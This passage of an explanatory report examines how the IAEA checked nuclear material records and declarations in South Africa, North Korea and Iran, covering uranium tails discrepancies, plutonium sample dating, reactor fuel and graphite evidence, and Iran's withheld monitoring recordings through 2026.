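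In 1992 the calculation showed an "apparent discrepancy" at both plants. According to von Baeckmann and colleagues, both discrepancies were in a direction consistent with missing uranium-235. The IAEA did not give their size in its reports to the General Conference. Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, estimated the Y Plant discrepancy in *High-Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons* (1993), using figures the AEC had made public and a total for the tails that was still unpublished.

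| Y Plant | Uranium-235 (kg) |
|---|---|
| In the tails if they were still natural uranium (370,643 kg × 0.711%) | 2,635 |
| In the tails at their estimated average (370,643 kg × 0.456%) | 1,690 |
| Extracted from the tails | 945 |
| Expected in the highly enriched stock, after allowing for start-ups and reactor fuel | 755 |
| Apparent discrepancy | 88 to 105 |

The last line is partly a guess. The AEC said that the uncertainty in the calculated stock, 526 kg, was more than five times the actual discrepancy, so the discrepancy was below about 105 kg. Cochran assumed that the AEC would have said "six times" if it could, which gives the lower figure of 88 kg, but he acknowledged that the true discrepancy might be smaller. A discrepancy of 105 kg would be more than four significant quantities of 25 kg each, but enough for only about two weapons of the simple South African design, which used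 a lot of uranium.

The uncertainty of 526 kg came almost entirely from the tails. The AEC put the standard error of their average enrichment at 0.071 percentage points. Across 370,643 kg of tails, that is 263 kg of uranium-235, and two standard errors make 526 kg. If the tails averaged 0.484% instead of 0.456%, a gap of 105 kg would disappear. But inspectors would have to know the average to within about 0.007 percentage points to rule out the loss of one significant quantity this way.

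The AEC had never measured the tails that well. It stored them as uranium hexafluoride in several hundred cylinders, which staff had filled in layers, typically five or six to a cylinder. The enrichment of the tails varied between 0.2% and 0.6% over the plant's life, and nobody had mixed the contents, so a sample from one layer might not represent the others.

The yearly MUF figures were not useful either, because the AEC had lacked instruments to measure material held up in the equipment, and managers had been unwilling to stop production to drain it. The team received the figures but left them out of its evaluation.

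### Narrowing the gap

Members of the team made four more visits to South Africa, where they went back through particular periods of operation and shutdown with AEC officials. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) reports that this substantially reduced the Y Plant discrepancy, though again it gives no figure. According to von Baeckmann and colleagues, the records of highly enriched uranium recovered after the plant closed were especially useful. This suggests that some of the missing uranium-235 had been inside the equipment.

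The team then took a different approach, asking how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have made. Inspectors examined thousands of operating records that showed, day by day, which separation units were available, how much uranium went in and at what enrichment, and what came out at each end. They also used technical reports on chemical losses specific to this plant's gas mixture and construction materials. Design capacity would have been a poor guide because, as *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa* (Institute for Science and International Security, 2015) notes, operating problems kept the output of weapon-grade uranium below expectations.

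The declared amount was consistent with what the plant could have produced. This is better evidence than the balance alone because it doesn't require knowing the average enrichment of the tails as precisely. If the plant could not have produced another 100 kg, a 100 kg gap in the balance is probably a measurement problem.

Still, the AEC supplied all of these records. The 1992 report found the electricity data, equipment availability and feed and product registers consistent with one another and with declared production, which makes forgery less likely. But there were no electricity data for 1978 and 1979, when the plant made its first highly enriched uranium. The IAEA took copies of several thousand records, along with specimens of the originals, presumably in part to check whether they were genuine.

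Imports were another weak point. The AEC withheld the shipping documents to protect its suppliers' identities, so inspectors could not compare its import figures with the sellers' paperwork. South Africa had bought natural uranium abroad for the Y Plant until 1979, and low enriched uranium for reactor fuel in 1981. Feeding the plant with low enriched uranium would have let it make more highly enriched uranium with the same effort, but the team analysed samples and found no sign of this.

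### The wrong numbers in the Z Plant's ledger

The IAEA left the Z Plant until later because the plant made only low enriched uranium. Inspectors used its operating records to model the plant day by day from start-up to the date of the first inventory. Von Baeckmann and colleagues report that, for one period, the operating records showed much more uranium-235 going to the tails store than the accounting records did.

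The accounts had used incorrect nominal values. For example, if a ledger assumes that tails contain 0.30% uranium-235 but the plant is actually leaving 0.35%, every 10 tonnes of tails holds 5 kg more uranium-235 than the ledger shows, and that 5 kg appears to be missing. Inspectors analysed samples from the stored tails and confirmed that the operating records were more accurate than the accounts. Correcting the accounts removed most of the discrepancy.

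### How confident the IAEA was

The 1993 report called it "reasonable to conclude", given the normal uncertainties in historical records, that the Y Plant's uranium-235 balance was consistent with its feed and that the declared highly enriched uranium was consistent with the plant's capacity. Von Baeckmann and colleagues saw no reason to think the first inventory incomplete, but acknowledged that some uncertainty remained, as it always does when a large nuclear programme comes under safeguards. The IAEA General Conference's resolution only took note of the report and asked South Africa to remain fully transparent, though Stumpf described the outcome as a positive verdict by the conference.

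Cochran was less satisfied. He pointed out that a better measurement of the tails was statistically as likely to widen the gap as to close it, and that only South Africa knew whether the missing uranium-235 was in the tails or hidden elsewhere. He wanted the IAEA or the United States to accept South Africa's offer of a more accurate measurement.

The discrepancy Cochran cited may be the gap before the team had finished reducing it, because he took it from a statement the AEC had made by July 1993. The capacity study also makes a large hidden stock unlikely, if the operating records are genuine. But the IAEA did not publish the remaining discrepancy, so outsiders cannot tell whether it exceeded one significant quantity.

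Decades after the inspections, a participant wrote for SIPRI (2023), a peace research institute in Stockholm, that verifying the material was complicated but well within the ability of the IAEA's accountants. The agency took much longer to reach a conclusion about the country as a whole. The Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* reports that the IAEA's safeguards statement for 2010 was the first to include South Africa among the states where the agency had found no indication of undeclared material or activities. By then the country had had an Additional Protocol for about eight years.

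### The weapons documents that South Africa destroyed

On 17 March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk ordered the weapons programme's documents destroyed. According to the IAEA's chronology, the destruction was finished on 23 March, the day before he told parliament that the programme had existed. By then inspectors had been working in the country for 16 months.

IAEA inspectors had come close to finding the weapons programme themselves. In 1992 they visited a military site at Vastrap, in the Kalahari Desert, where their hosts showed them a shed used for storage and repairs. It later emerged that the site had two shafts for underground nuclear tests. Rosenthal and colleagues write that IAEA pressure to explain this site, another abandoned building and some of the inventory discrepancies contributed to South Africa's decision to disclose the programme.

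Despite the destruction, the surviving records of how workers had dismantled the weapons' uranium parts were detailed enough for inspectors to match ARMSCOR's figures with the AEC's ledger. After auditing the transfers, the team concluded that all the highly enriched uranium supplied for weapons had been returned before the agreement entered into force.

The history of the weapons was harder to check. Inspectors had log books showing how each device was built, handwritten lists of dismantled parts, some damaged components and the memories of staff. Serial numbers on the remaining parts matched the records. But without the full design files, inspectors could not independently establish how far research on more advanced weapons had gone. No inspection could prove that nobody had kept a copy of those files.

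The order to destroy documents did not cause all of the gaps. South Africa said it had never recorded how much natural and depleted uranium went into experimental devices, or how workers dismantled the first device, which it had built for a possible test. The team saw no sign that substantial amounts of natural or depleted uranium were missing, but it had no record of the original transfers to compare with the amounts returned.

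The IAEA's team recommended destroying the remaining sensitive drawings and photographs, because drawings of a working bomb would help anyone who stole them. It asked South Africa to keep the archive records for three months in case of further questions, and then to destroy those as well.

### Why the production records survived

South Africa had no comprehensive safeguards agreement until September 1991, 19 months after the Y Plant closed, so the five-year rule is not why the plant's records survived. Even a rule reaching back five years from the agreement would have covered only about three of the nearly twelve years in which the plant made highly enriched uranium. The IAEA noted in 1992 that many records went back to the mid-1970s and that "fortunately" nobody had destroyed them.

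It did not explain why, but three reasons are likely. The AEC drew up material balances alongside its financial audits, with particular attention to the highly enriched product. The Y Plant was also a test bed for the Z Plant, so engineers would have found its operating data useful. And from late 1989 the government was preparing to join the treaty, which gave it a motive to keep evidence of what it had produced.

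Records kept for these purposes have gaps wherever the owner considers the material to be of little value. The AEC measured its enriched uranium well but neglected the tails, which its managers considered nearly worthless. South Africa gave much the same reason for having no records of the natural and depleted uranium in its experimental devices. By Cochran's figures, the tails held more than twice as much uranium-235 as the product, so they were just as important to an inspector.

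The new agreement required South Africa to keep records on nuclear material from September 1991 onwards, but it probably did not require the country to keep logs from a plant that had already closed. Inspectors were still relying on those logs two years later, and they could do so because South Africa had chosen to open its archives. The IAEA was checking North Korea's first inventory at the same time, but North Korea did not open its archives.

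## North Korea: records contradicted by samples

North Korea's comprehensive safeguards agreement entered into force on 10 April 1992, more than six years after the country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Fischer (1997), in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*, an extract from a history published by the agency, writes that North Korea's initial report, submitted on 4 May, listed several plants that the IAEA had not officially known about. The two most important for plutonium were at Yongbyon, a nuclear centre about 100 km north of Pyongyang: a small reactor that had been running since 1986 and a reprocessing plant that North Korea called the Radiochemical Laboratory.

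North Korean officials said the plant had separated plutonium only once, in the spring of 1990, from damaged fuel rods. *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright 1994) puts the plutonium in those rods at about 130 grams, of which the plant recovered about 90 grams. Fischer gives the amount shown to inspectors as less than 100 grams, and the IAEA's main reports on the dispute include no figure. Ninety grams is about a ninetieth of a significant quantity, so the main question was whether North Korea had separated more. The 40 grams or so that the plant did not recover had gone into the waste or stayed in the equipment, where inspectors could look for traces.

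### What the samples showed

Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the waste, and wiped the insides of the glove boxes where staff had handled freshly purified plutonium. North Korean technicians had to improvise to reach the most radioactive waste, and officials told the IAEA that some of the technicians received excessive doses of radiation. Laboratories in Austria, other European countries and the United States analysed the samples. In July 1992, the results began to conflict with North Korea's declaration.

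The wipes could show when someone had purified the plutonium. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, so freshly purified plutonium contains almost none and then accumulates it at a known rate. If A is the number of americium-241 atoms in a sample and P is the number of plutonium-241 atoms remaining, the time since separation is:

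t = (14.3 years / ln 2) × ln(1 + A/P)

The formula ignores the decay of americium, which is negligible over a few years because its half-life is more than 400 years. For every 100 remaining atoms of plutonium-241, a sample should contain about 5 atoms of americium after one year, 10 after two and 16 after three. According to Albright, the IAEA's results suggested separate operations in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

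Such dates can be wrong. A wipe that picks up residue from two operations gives a date in between, so a mixture of plutonium from 1989 and 1991 could look like plutonium from 1990. Poor purification leaves some americium behind, which makes the plutonium look older than it is. But neither error would make plutonium from 1990 look as if it came from 1991, so the latest date is hard to reconcile with North Korea's account.

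Plutonium isotope ratios can show whether two samples came from the same fuel, but not when the plutonium was separated. In a reactor, some of the plutonium-239 captures another neutron and becomes plutonium-240, so the share of plutonium-240 grows with irradiation. Reprocessing separates elements but not isotopes of the same element, so the purified plutonium and the traces left in the waste should have had the same ratio, but they did not. The IAEA's *Application des garanties en République populaire démocratique de Corée* (2011) concludes that the plutonium and waste did not come from the same irradiated material or the same operation, and that North Korea had recovered more plutonium than it declared.

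North Korea replied that waste from a 1975 experiment, which used fuel from a research reactor, had mixed with the newer waste. It also said that the IAEA had not allowed properly for uneven irradiation in the reactor. Both explanations were physically possible. Logs of transfers between waste tanks could have supported the first, and records of control rod positions could have supported the second, but North Korea supplied few operating records. Albright reports that some American and IAEA officials thought its account of the reactor could explain a few of the differences, but not the measurements from the glove boxes.

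The samples showed that the declaration was wrong, but not by how much, because dating a speck of plutonium from a wipe doesn't reveal how many grams passed through the glove box. Inspectors considered two possible sources for the extra plutonium. It might amount to a few tens of grams at most if it came from the research reactor, but could be several kilograms if it came from the newer reactor at Yongbyon.

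### The request for a special inspection

To find the missing quantity, inspectors could have measured all the waste and estimated how much fuel the plant had processed. Reprocessing leaves behind radioactive fission products, the remains of split uranium and plutonium atoms, in proportion to the energy the fuel has produced.

American satellite photographs showed two apparent waste sites missing from the initial report. At one, workers had covered a concrete structure with earth and landscaped it. The other was a building about 150 metres from the reprocessing plant. Early photographs showed two storeys, but later ones showed only the upper storey because someone had piled earth around the lower one. Trenches, possibly for pipes, had once connected the building to the plant. IAEA officials visited it on 14 September 1992, before they received the photographs, and saw only a one-storey building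 under military control.

On 9 February 1993, IAEA Director General Hans Blix requested a special inspection. He asked for access to the two sites, "relevant historical records" and waste records, according to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993). He needed both the records and the access because inspectors could use a waste log to trace where the plant had sent its waste, and samples to check whether the log was right.

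North Korea refused access to the sites. It said they were military and had nothing to do with its nuclear work, and accused the IAEA of using fabricated intelligence from the United States, a hostile power. It argued that opening one military site would lead to demands for another. The fear of espionage was understandable in a country still formally at war, but the IAEA had offered to discuss arrangements to protect military secrets. The IAEA's suspicion came from its own samples as well as the photographs.

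The IAEA's Board declared the access "essential and urgent" on 25 February, and North Korea announced on 12 March that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the Board found the country in non-compliance and referred the case to the UN Security Council. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, a day before it was due to take effect, but still refused the special inspection.

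A special inspection in Romania the year before had gone much more smoothly. According to the United Nations, Romania's authorities requested it themselves after discovering undeclared research under the former regime. Inspectors confirmed that a laboratory had separated about 100 milligrams of plutonium in December 1985. Fischer describes the North Korean request as the IAEA's first attempt to use a special inspection at an undeclared location. The IAEA had no way to enter without North Korea's consent.

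According to the 2011 IAEA report, North Korea ran a pilot fuel plant from 1983 to 1986 and said it had destroyed all the plant's operating records in 1991, before its safeguards agreement took effect. Those records could have helped inspectors estimate how much fuel the country had made in its early years. On the least demanding reading of the five-year rule, North Korea would have been free to destroy nearly all of them by 1991.

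### What the fuel rods could have proved

The reactor's fuel offered another way to test North Korea's account. American officials believed the reactor had been shut down for 70 to 100 days in 1989, long enough to remove much of its fuel. Albright estimated North Korea could have unloaded at least half of the core, containing 7 to 14 kg of plutonium. North Korea insisted that, apart from a few damaged rods, the original fuel was still in the reactor. If that was true, North Korea could not have separated several kilograms of plutonium from the reactor's fuel.

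Knowing the core's average burn-up (the energy produced per tonne of fuel) would not have settled the matter. The table shows what different averages would imply for a reactor producing 25 megawatts of heat. The first and last rows are Albright's figures. The middle row uses his central plutonium estimate and the same arithmetic for the rest.

| Average burn-up (megawatt-days per tonne) | Plutonium in the core | Equivalent days at full power | Average output if the fuel dated from 1986 | Average output if it dated from 1989 |
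|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 17 kg | 800 | 25% | 45% |
| 600 | 25 kg | 1,200 | 40% | 65% |
| 800 | 33 kg | 1,600 | 55% | 85% |

Albright thought 85% was probably not credible for this reactor, but the middle row would fit either history. To tell the two histories apart, inspectors wanted to measure a few hundred rods from known positions among the roughly 7,700 in the core.

A rod's position matters because fuel near the centre of a core burns several times faster than fuel near the edge. A burn-up of 300 megawatt-days per tonne might be normal after eight years for a rod at the edge, but in a rod at the centre, surrounded by rods at 900, it would suggest that someone had inserted the rod later. Replacing the whole core would not create such a mismatch, but it would change the mix of fission products in the rods. Some fission products decay within a few years and others last for decades,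 so their proportions depend partly on when the fuel was in use.

An operator can rewrite a power log, but can't alter the fission products inside thousands of intact rods to match it. If North Korea's account was true, measuring the rods could also have helped it by confirming the long irradiation it claimed.

The IAEA told North Korea in February 1993 that the agency would need to select, separate and secure certain rods during unloading. North Korea began unloading the reactor on 7 May 1994 without these measures, and informed the IAEA five days later. By 27 May almost half the fuel was out. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported Blix's warning that within days it would be too late to select rods properly. Workers were using a new unloading machine and, according to one IAEA official, working around the clock.

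North Korea offered to let inspectors sample the rods later, in the storage pond. The IAEA refused because it would no longer know where in the core each rod had been. It proposed three other methods, but North Korea rejected them all. The IAEA found no technical or safety reason to reject any of them, according to its *Implementation of the Agreement Between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1994). In early June the IAEA reported that the opportunity had been lost and that the situation was irreversible. North Korea finished unloading the rods on 21 June.

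The rods were still in the pond, but much of their value as evidence depended on knowing their positions. That summer North Korea also refused to let inspectors audit the accounting and operating records at the reactor and the reprocessing plant.

In October 1994, North Korea and the United States signed the Agreed Framework, which froze activity at Yongbyon and postponed full verification of the initial report. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002) describes 17 rounds of technical talks, which at first focused on preserving relevant information and made no progress on the main issues. In 2000 the IAEA estimated that checking the initial report would take three to four years, but North Korea refused to discuss the work. It ended the freeze in December 2002, expelled the inspectors, and later announced that it had reprocessed the 8,000 rods by the end of June 2003, which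 would mean that the rods, too, no longer existed.

### Influence on the Additional Protocol

According to Rosenthal and colleagues, Iraq was the main reason for the Additional Protocol, and North Korea made the need for it more urgent. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had carried out secret nuclear work at its Tuwaitha research centre, in buildings close to those the IAEA had been inspecting. In South Africa, the IAEA learned what was involved in checking that a declaration was complete when the state cooperated.

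The North Korean case showed that the IAEA could not easily rely on special inspections for access to undeclared places. Rosenthal and colleagues write that states had come to see these inspections as confrontational and suitable only when the Director General had a compelling case. The Protocol's complementary access gives inspectors a more routine way to request entry. The Board had also accepted the IAEA's use of intelligence from member states in the North Korean case, which set a useful precedent for using outside information to question declarations.

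The dispute also showed the value of sampling. The IAEA began a programme to strengthen safeguards in 1993, and the Board accepted environmental sampling during inspections in 1995. The Protocol extended sampling to other places. These changes would not have forced North Korea to open the waste sites, because a state that refuses a special inspection can refuse complementary access too. But inspectors elsewhere could now ask to see a suspicious building without first persuading the Board that there was a crisis.

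### The 18,000 pages

In 2008, North Korea gave the United States about 18,000 pages of records on its reactor and reprocessing work, dating back to 1986. By then it had tested a nuclear device and agreed, in talks with five other countries, to shut down Yongbyon. IAEA inspectors had returned in 2007, but their arrangement with North Korea covered only monitoring the shutdown, not accounting for nuclear material.

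North Korea and the United States disagreed about how much plutonium North Korea had. *Using the Graphite Isotope Ratio Method to Verify the DPRK's Plutonium-Production Declaration* (Kang, 2011) cites one press report that North Korea had declared 37 kg and another that it had declared 30.8 kg of separated plutonium. These figures may be compatible, because Albright estimated in an article reproduced by the International Panel on Fissile Materials that fuel from the reactor's latest core held another 6 to 7 kg, which would bring the total to about 37 kg. American estimates of the separated plutonium alone went up to 50 kg.

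Reactor logs could help to test these figures. Albright's rule for this type of reactor is about 0.9 grams of plutonium for each megawatt-day, give or take up to 10%. With daily power records, an analyst can add up the heat and calculate the plutonium:

Plutonium (kg) = total heat (megawatt-days) × 0.0009

The gap between 30.8 kg and 50 kg of plutonium is about 19 kg, which would take about 21,000 megawatt-days to produce. To hide that production, North Korea would have had to remove about 850 days of operation at the full power of 25 megawatts from the logs. Refuelling records could also show what workers did during the 1989 shutdown, and reprocessing records could show how many times the reprocessing plant had run and how much plutonium it had lost to waste.

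The US government does not appear to have published the records or a full assessment of them. In *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons*, Congressional Research Service analyst Nikitin (2011) still estimated the separated plutonium at 30 to 50 kg. This public estimate does not reflect any substantial reduction in uncertainty from the records.

Even a perfect match between the records would not have proved them accurate, because North Korea had written all of them and had known since 1992 which discrepancies they needed to explain. In South Africa, inspectors could compare production logs with samples of stored tails and question the people who had run the plant. Analysts who had only North Korea's records could look for contradictions in them, but could not go to Yongbyon to check a waste tank.

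The old samples still provided an independent check on North Korea's records. If the IAEA dated the samples correctly, complete reprocessing records should show operations in 1989 and 1991 as well as 1990. A log showing only the 1990 operation would repeat the original declaration in more detail. North Korea had produced records covering 22 years, far more than a five-year retention rule guarantees, but their age is not evidence that they are accurate.

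### Reading the history in the reactor's graphite

The best remaining physical evidence was probably the graphite in the reactor's core. The core contains about 300 tonnes of it, to slow neutrons so they can split more uranium. Workers replace the fuel, but according to Albright they had never removed the graphite. Tiny impurities in the graphite change as they absorb neutrons, leaving a cumulative trace of the reactor's operation.

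Steve Fetter proposed using such traces to estimate plutonium production in 1993, and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States developed the idea into the graphite isotope ratio method. For a reactor with relatively little neutron exposure, boron is a good indicator. Natural boron is 19.9% boron-10 and 80.1% boron-11, a ratio of about 0.248. Boron-10 absorbs neutrons much more readily, so the ratio falls as the reactor runs. Ignoring the small loss of boron-11, the relationship is roughly:

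R = R₀ × e^(−σΦ)

R₀ is the natural ratio, R is the measured ratio, σ is boron-10's tendency to absorb neutrons and Φ is the total neutron exposure. In one column of Kang's simulated core, the ratio fell to 0.0033 near the middle and 0.0507 at the bottom. By this formula, the bottom received a little over a third as much exposure as the middle.

Kang describes how to convert such ratios into kilograms of plutonium. Workers drill out graphite samples about 1 cm wide and 2 cm long, and a laboratory measures the boron ratio in each. A computer model uses each ratio to calculate how much plutonium was made in the nearby fuel. A second calculation fits a three-dimensional map to these local values and adds up the plutonium across the core. Kang's example uses 200 sampling points in one quarter of the core, which is enough if the four quarters are alike. That assumption would need checking at Yongbyon,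 since North Korea had told the IAEA that early irradiation there was uneven.

The method gave 42.84 kg in Kang's test, against 42.39 kg from a more detailed model of the core, a difference of 1.1%. This is encouraging, but both figures come from simulations. Kang had no graphite from Yongbyon, so the test did not account for sampling errors, unexpected impurities or mistakes in the assumed reactor design. Kang reports that the method had given accurate estimates when the American laboratory tested it on real plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington state.

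Even a 10% error could be acceptable, because the uncertainty would be about 4 kg, less than the 7 to 14 kg that Albright thought North Korea might have removed in 1989. Inspectors could compare the lifetime total with the plutonium in all the declared fuel, and would probably notice an undeclared batch of that size. They would not notice a few extra grams, and they could not use the graphite to check plutonium from the older research reactor.

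Graphite also can't show when the reactor made its plutonium or how much North Korea later separated. Inspectors would still need reprocessing records, waste measurements and a count of the remaining fuel. If the reactor runs again, the new exposure adds to the old, and inspectors would have to subtract the later production to find the earlier total.

In October 2008, North Korea agreed to let foreign experts study the graphite. Albright considered this access the main reason to support the verification deal. But in April 2009 North Korea ended cooperation with the IAEA and told the inspectors to leave, and Kang was still waiting for samples in 2011. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the IAEA still had no access to Yongbyon in August 2021.

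## Iran: an old uranium discrepancy and monitoring data held by the state

Iran's comprehensive safeguards agreement entered into force on 15 May 1974, and from then on Iran had a duty to declare its nuclear material and keep records of it. South Africa and North Korea, by contrast, came under safeguards only after doing much of the work that inspectors wanted to examine. Even so, the IAEA has spent years trying to find out what happened to a small amount of uranium metal that Iran made in or before 2003. It has also lost track of Iran's production of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and, since June 2025, of a stock of highly enriched uranium.

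### Uranium metal from the Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratory

Iranian scientists produced uranium metal in experiments at the Jabr Ibn Hayan Multipurpose Laboratories (JHL) in Tehran. Iran later sent uranium from the laboratory to its conversion plant at Isfahan, where workers dissolved it. Dissolving scrap usually allows a better measurement, because staff can mix the solution until one sample represents the whole. The IAEA found less uranium than Iran had declared. In November 2023, Director General Rafael Grossi told the Board that Iran still had to resolve the discrepancy in the plant's material balance (IAEA, 2023).

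The IAEA offered an explanation in May 2025 in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), an assessment its Board had requested six months earlier. *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025) summarises it. The IAEA believes the experiments yielded about 10 kg of undeclared uranium metal, and that some of this went to Lavisan-Shian, a former headquarters of Iran's nuclear weapons programme. At least twice in 2003, staff there drilled and processed uranium to make neutron sources, which help start the chain reaction in a bomb.

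The IAEA could not determine whether the 10 kg was still missing, had been used up or had been mixed with declared material. The figure is an estimate of the metal Iran made without declaring it, so it may differ from the gap inspectors measured at Isfahan.

Ten kilograms of natural uranium is a trivial amount. The IAEA's significant quantity for natural uranium is 10 tonnes, a thousand times as much, and 10 kg contains only about 71 grams of uranium-235. The uranium matters because of what Iran may have used it for, and because a state that left it out of its declarations may have left out other things. The same assessment found no credible indications of an ongoing, undeclared structured nuclear programme, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* emphasised.

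The assessment that linked the 2003 drilling to the laboratory's metal came twenty-two years later. If Iran had applied the five-year rule in its least demanding form, it could have discarded the laboratory's 2003 records in 2008.

### Iran's answer

Iran denies that any uranium was missing. In its *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), it replied that there had been "no material imbalance" at the laboratory. Iran said the material had been under IAEA seal from 2003 until workers dissolved it at Isfahan, and that inspectors had verified it repeatedly.

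The seals are good evidence that nobody removed uranium after 2003, but they can't show how much was in the containers when inspectors sealed them. If someone had taken metal out beforehand, the seals would have stayed intact and the material would still have come up short when workers dissolved it. The repeated verifications are a better argument, but their value depends on what inspectors did, because checking a seal or weighing a closed drum would not reveal how much of the contents was uranium. The figure Iran originally declared for the scrap may also have been too high by mistake. The original weights and analyses and a dated log of where the metal went in 2003 would help decide between these explanations.

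Iran also objects that the Board closed its consideration of past nuclear issues in December 2015, and that the IAEA has reopened them using forged documents from Israel. The complaint about Israeli documents is relevant to what happened at Lavisan-Shian, but much less to the shortfall, which the IAEA found through its own measurements. Iran listed the claim about a uranium metal disc among the new allegations in the 2025 assessment, but the IAEA had given Iran its technical assessment of that disc in January 2022 (IAEA, 2025). The link between the disc and the laboratory does appear to have been new.

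The argument about closure matters more for record-keeping. INFCIRC/153 sets no time limit on requests for clarification, and Albright and colleagues report that the IAEA found new questions when it evaluated its information in 2018 and 2019. The agency also described Lavisan-Shian as "no longer outstanding", which it distinguishes from "resolved". A state may reasonably miss that distinction. Once the Board has closed a file, officials have less reason to keep the papers, and the agreement does not require them to do so in case the IAEA reopens it.

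The IAEA also has physical evidence. In 2019 its inspectors found man-made uranium particles at Turquz-Abad, a warehouse site in Tehran where the agency believes Iran stored material from the laboratory. Iran attributes the particles to sabotage and complains that the IAEA never shared the comparison linking them to the laboratory. As in North Korea, samples can cast doubt on a declaration without showing how much material is involved.

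The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (4 June 2026) lists the issues from the 2025 assessment as unresolved. Iran did not discuss them with the agency during the reporting period. The IAEA says it cannot provide assurance that Iran's nuclear programme is exclusively peaceful until Iran helps to resolve them.

### Recordings that stayed in Iran

The second problem began with monitoring that Iran's safeguards agreement did not require. Under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), a 2015 deal with six world powers, Iran let the IAEA monitor workshops that made centrifuge parts. The United States left the deal in 2018 and reimposed sanctions. Iran's parliament then passed a law to end the extra monitoring, and the law took effect in February 2021.

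To avoid a complete break, Iran and the IAEA reached an understanding on 21 February 2021 that would last up to three months. The agency's equipment would go on recording, but Iran would keep the recordings. Iran's Atomic Energy Organization said it would hand them over if the United States lifted sanctions within the three months, and would otherwise erase them. In May they extended the arrangement by a month, to 24 June. In September 2021 Iran and the IAEA agreed that inspectors could service the equipment and replace the storage media, which would remain in Iran under joint seals.

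According to the IAEA (2023), the data was stored so that the agency could later recover and re-establish continuity of knowledge. This is an unbroken record, from seals, cameras and accounts, of where material or equipment has been. It lets inspectors check only what has changed since their last visit. If the record is broken, they have to establish a new starting point and may never learn what happened in between.

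Joint seals were a sensible compromise, but they protect recordings mainly against secret tampering. Iran could still have broken the seals and erased everything, and the IAEA would have known only that the evidence was gone. The agency couldn't review the footage while Iran held it, so if a camera had failed or someone had blocked its view, inspectors might not have found out until much later, when the missing footage could not be replaced.

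In June 2022, after the Board criticised Iran's cooperation over the undeclared sites, Iran removed 27 cameras and other monitoring equipment. Grossi warned that the IAEA would be unable to maintain continuity of knowledge within three or four weeks. A year later, the IAEA (2023) reported that it had been unable to do this monitoring for two and a quarter years, and that it had had no equipment installed and operating for this purpose since June 2022.

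If Iran released every recording, the IAEA could therefore reconstruct at most about 15 months, from late February 2021 to early June 2022. Suppose Iran declared that it had made 2,000 centrifuge rotors in those months and another 2,000 over the following year. Inspectors could compare the first figure with the footage. For the second, they could count the rotors Iran showed them, but the count would not reveal whether Iran had made 500 more and put them elsewhere.

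After a joint statement in March 2023, Iran allowed some installation and servicing of equipment, but in November Grossi reported no further progress. The IAEA (2025) still could not verify Iran's production and stock of rotor tubes, bellows (the flexible joints in a rotor) and assembled rotors, or its production of uranium ore concentrate.

Iran argues that it was entitled to end this monitoring. It had applied the Additional Protocol voluntarily and never brought it into force, and it says that paragraphs 26 and 36 of the 2015 deal let it stop performing its commitments once others had broken theirs. The IAEA points out that resolutions of its Board and the Security Council call on Iran to apply the Protocol. In February 2021 Iran also stopped applying modified Code 3.1, the part of its Subsidiary Arrangements that requires early design information on new plants. The IAEA objects more firmly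 to this because it regards the code as a binding obligation.

The five-year rule did not apply to the recordings, because they came from IAEA equipment, much of it in workshops that held no nuclear material. Only the 2021 understanding set terms for keeping them, and it allowed Iran to make their preservation depend on a dispute with another government.

### The attacks of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. The same day, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but that morning Israel began attacking Iran, including several of its nuclear plants. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June, and the attacks ended two days later. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began, and by the end of June it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors.

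The attacks affected seven plants that had held nuclear material. In July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. On 9 September, in Cairo, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed on procedures for resuming inspections and reports. Iran declared that agreement terminated on 20 November, the day the Board asked in a resolution for details of the uranium stock. On 28 February 2026, two days after a round of indirect US-Iran talks, the United States and Israel attacked again, and the IAEA again stopped its work in the country.

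Inspectors have since returned to the Bushehr nuclear power plant, on 1–3 June and 12–15 September 2026. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the plant's reactor runs on Russian uranium enriched to 4.5%. The visits are useful, but Bushehr is an item facility, where accounting is fairly simple. The enrichment and conversion plants remain closed to inspectors.

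Iran also stopped sending accounting reports. Article 68 of its agreement requires it to send a special report without delay when nuclear material may have been lost. The IAEA reminded Iran of this on 7 November 2025, but by June 2026 it had received no information on the status of any declared plant except Bushehr, or of the nuclear material at those other plants. Iran may not know what is under the rubble, but it could send a provisional report listing what each plant held before the attacks and what it believes survived, and correct it later, as the model agreement allows.

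The new Isfahan plant is an even harder case. Inspectors have earlier inventories for the other enrichment plants, but no inspector has ever seen this one. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where it was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran had told the agency in February that the plant had been "subjected to" attack.

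### Missing, withheld and never made

The gaps in the IAEA's knowledge have different causes, and Iran could repair some of them much more easily than others.

| Period | What the IAEA lacks | Cause | What could still help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2003 | Evidence of where about 10 kg of uranium metal went | Records are missing, or Iran has not shown them | Laboratory notes, interviews, analyses of waste |
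| February 2021 to June 2022 | Recordings of centrifuge production | Iran withheld them | The recordings, if they survive |
| From June 2022 | Further recordings of centrifuge production | Nobody made them | Purchase records and a count of machines, for a rough estimate |
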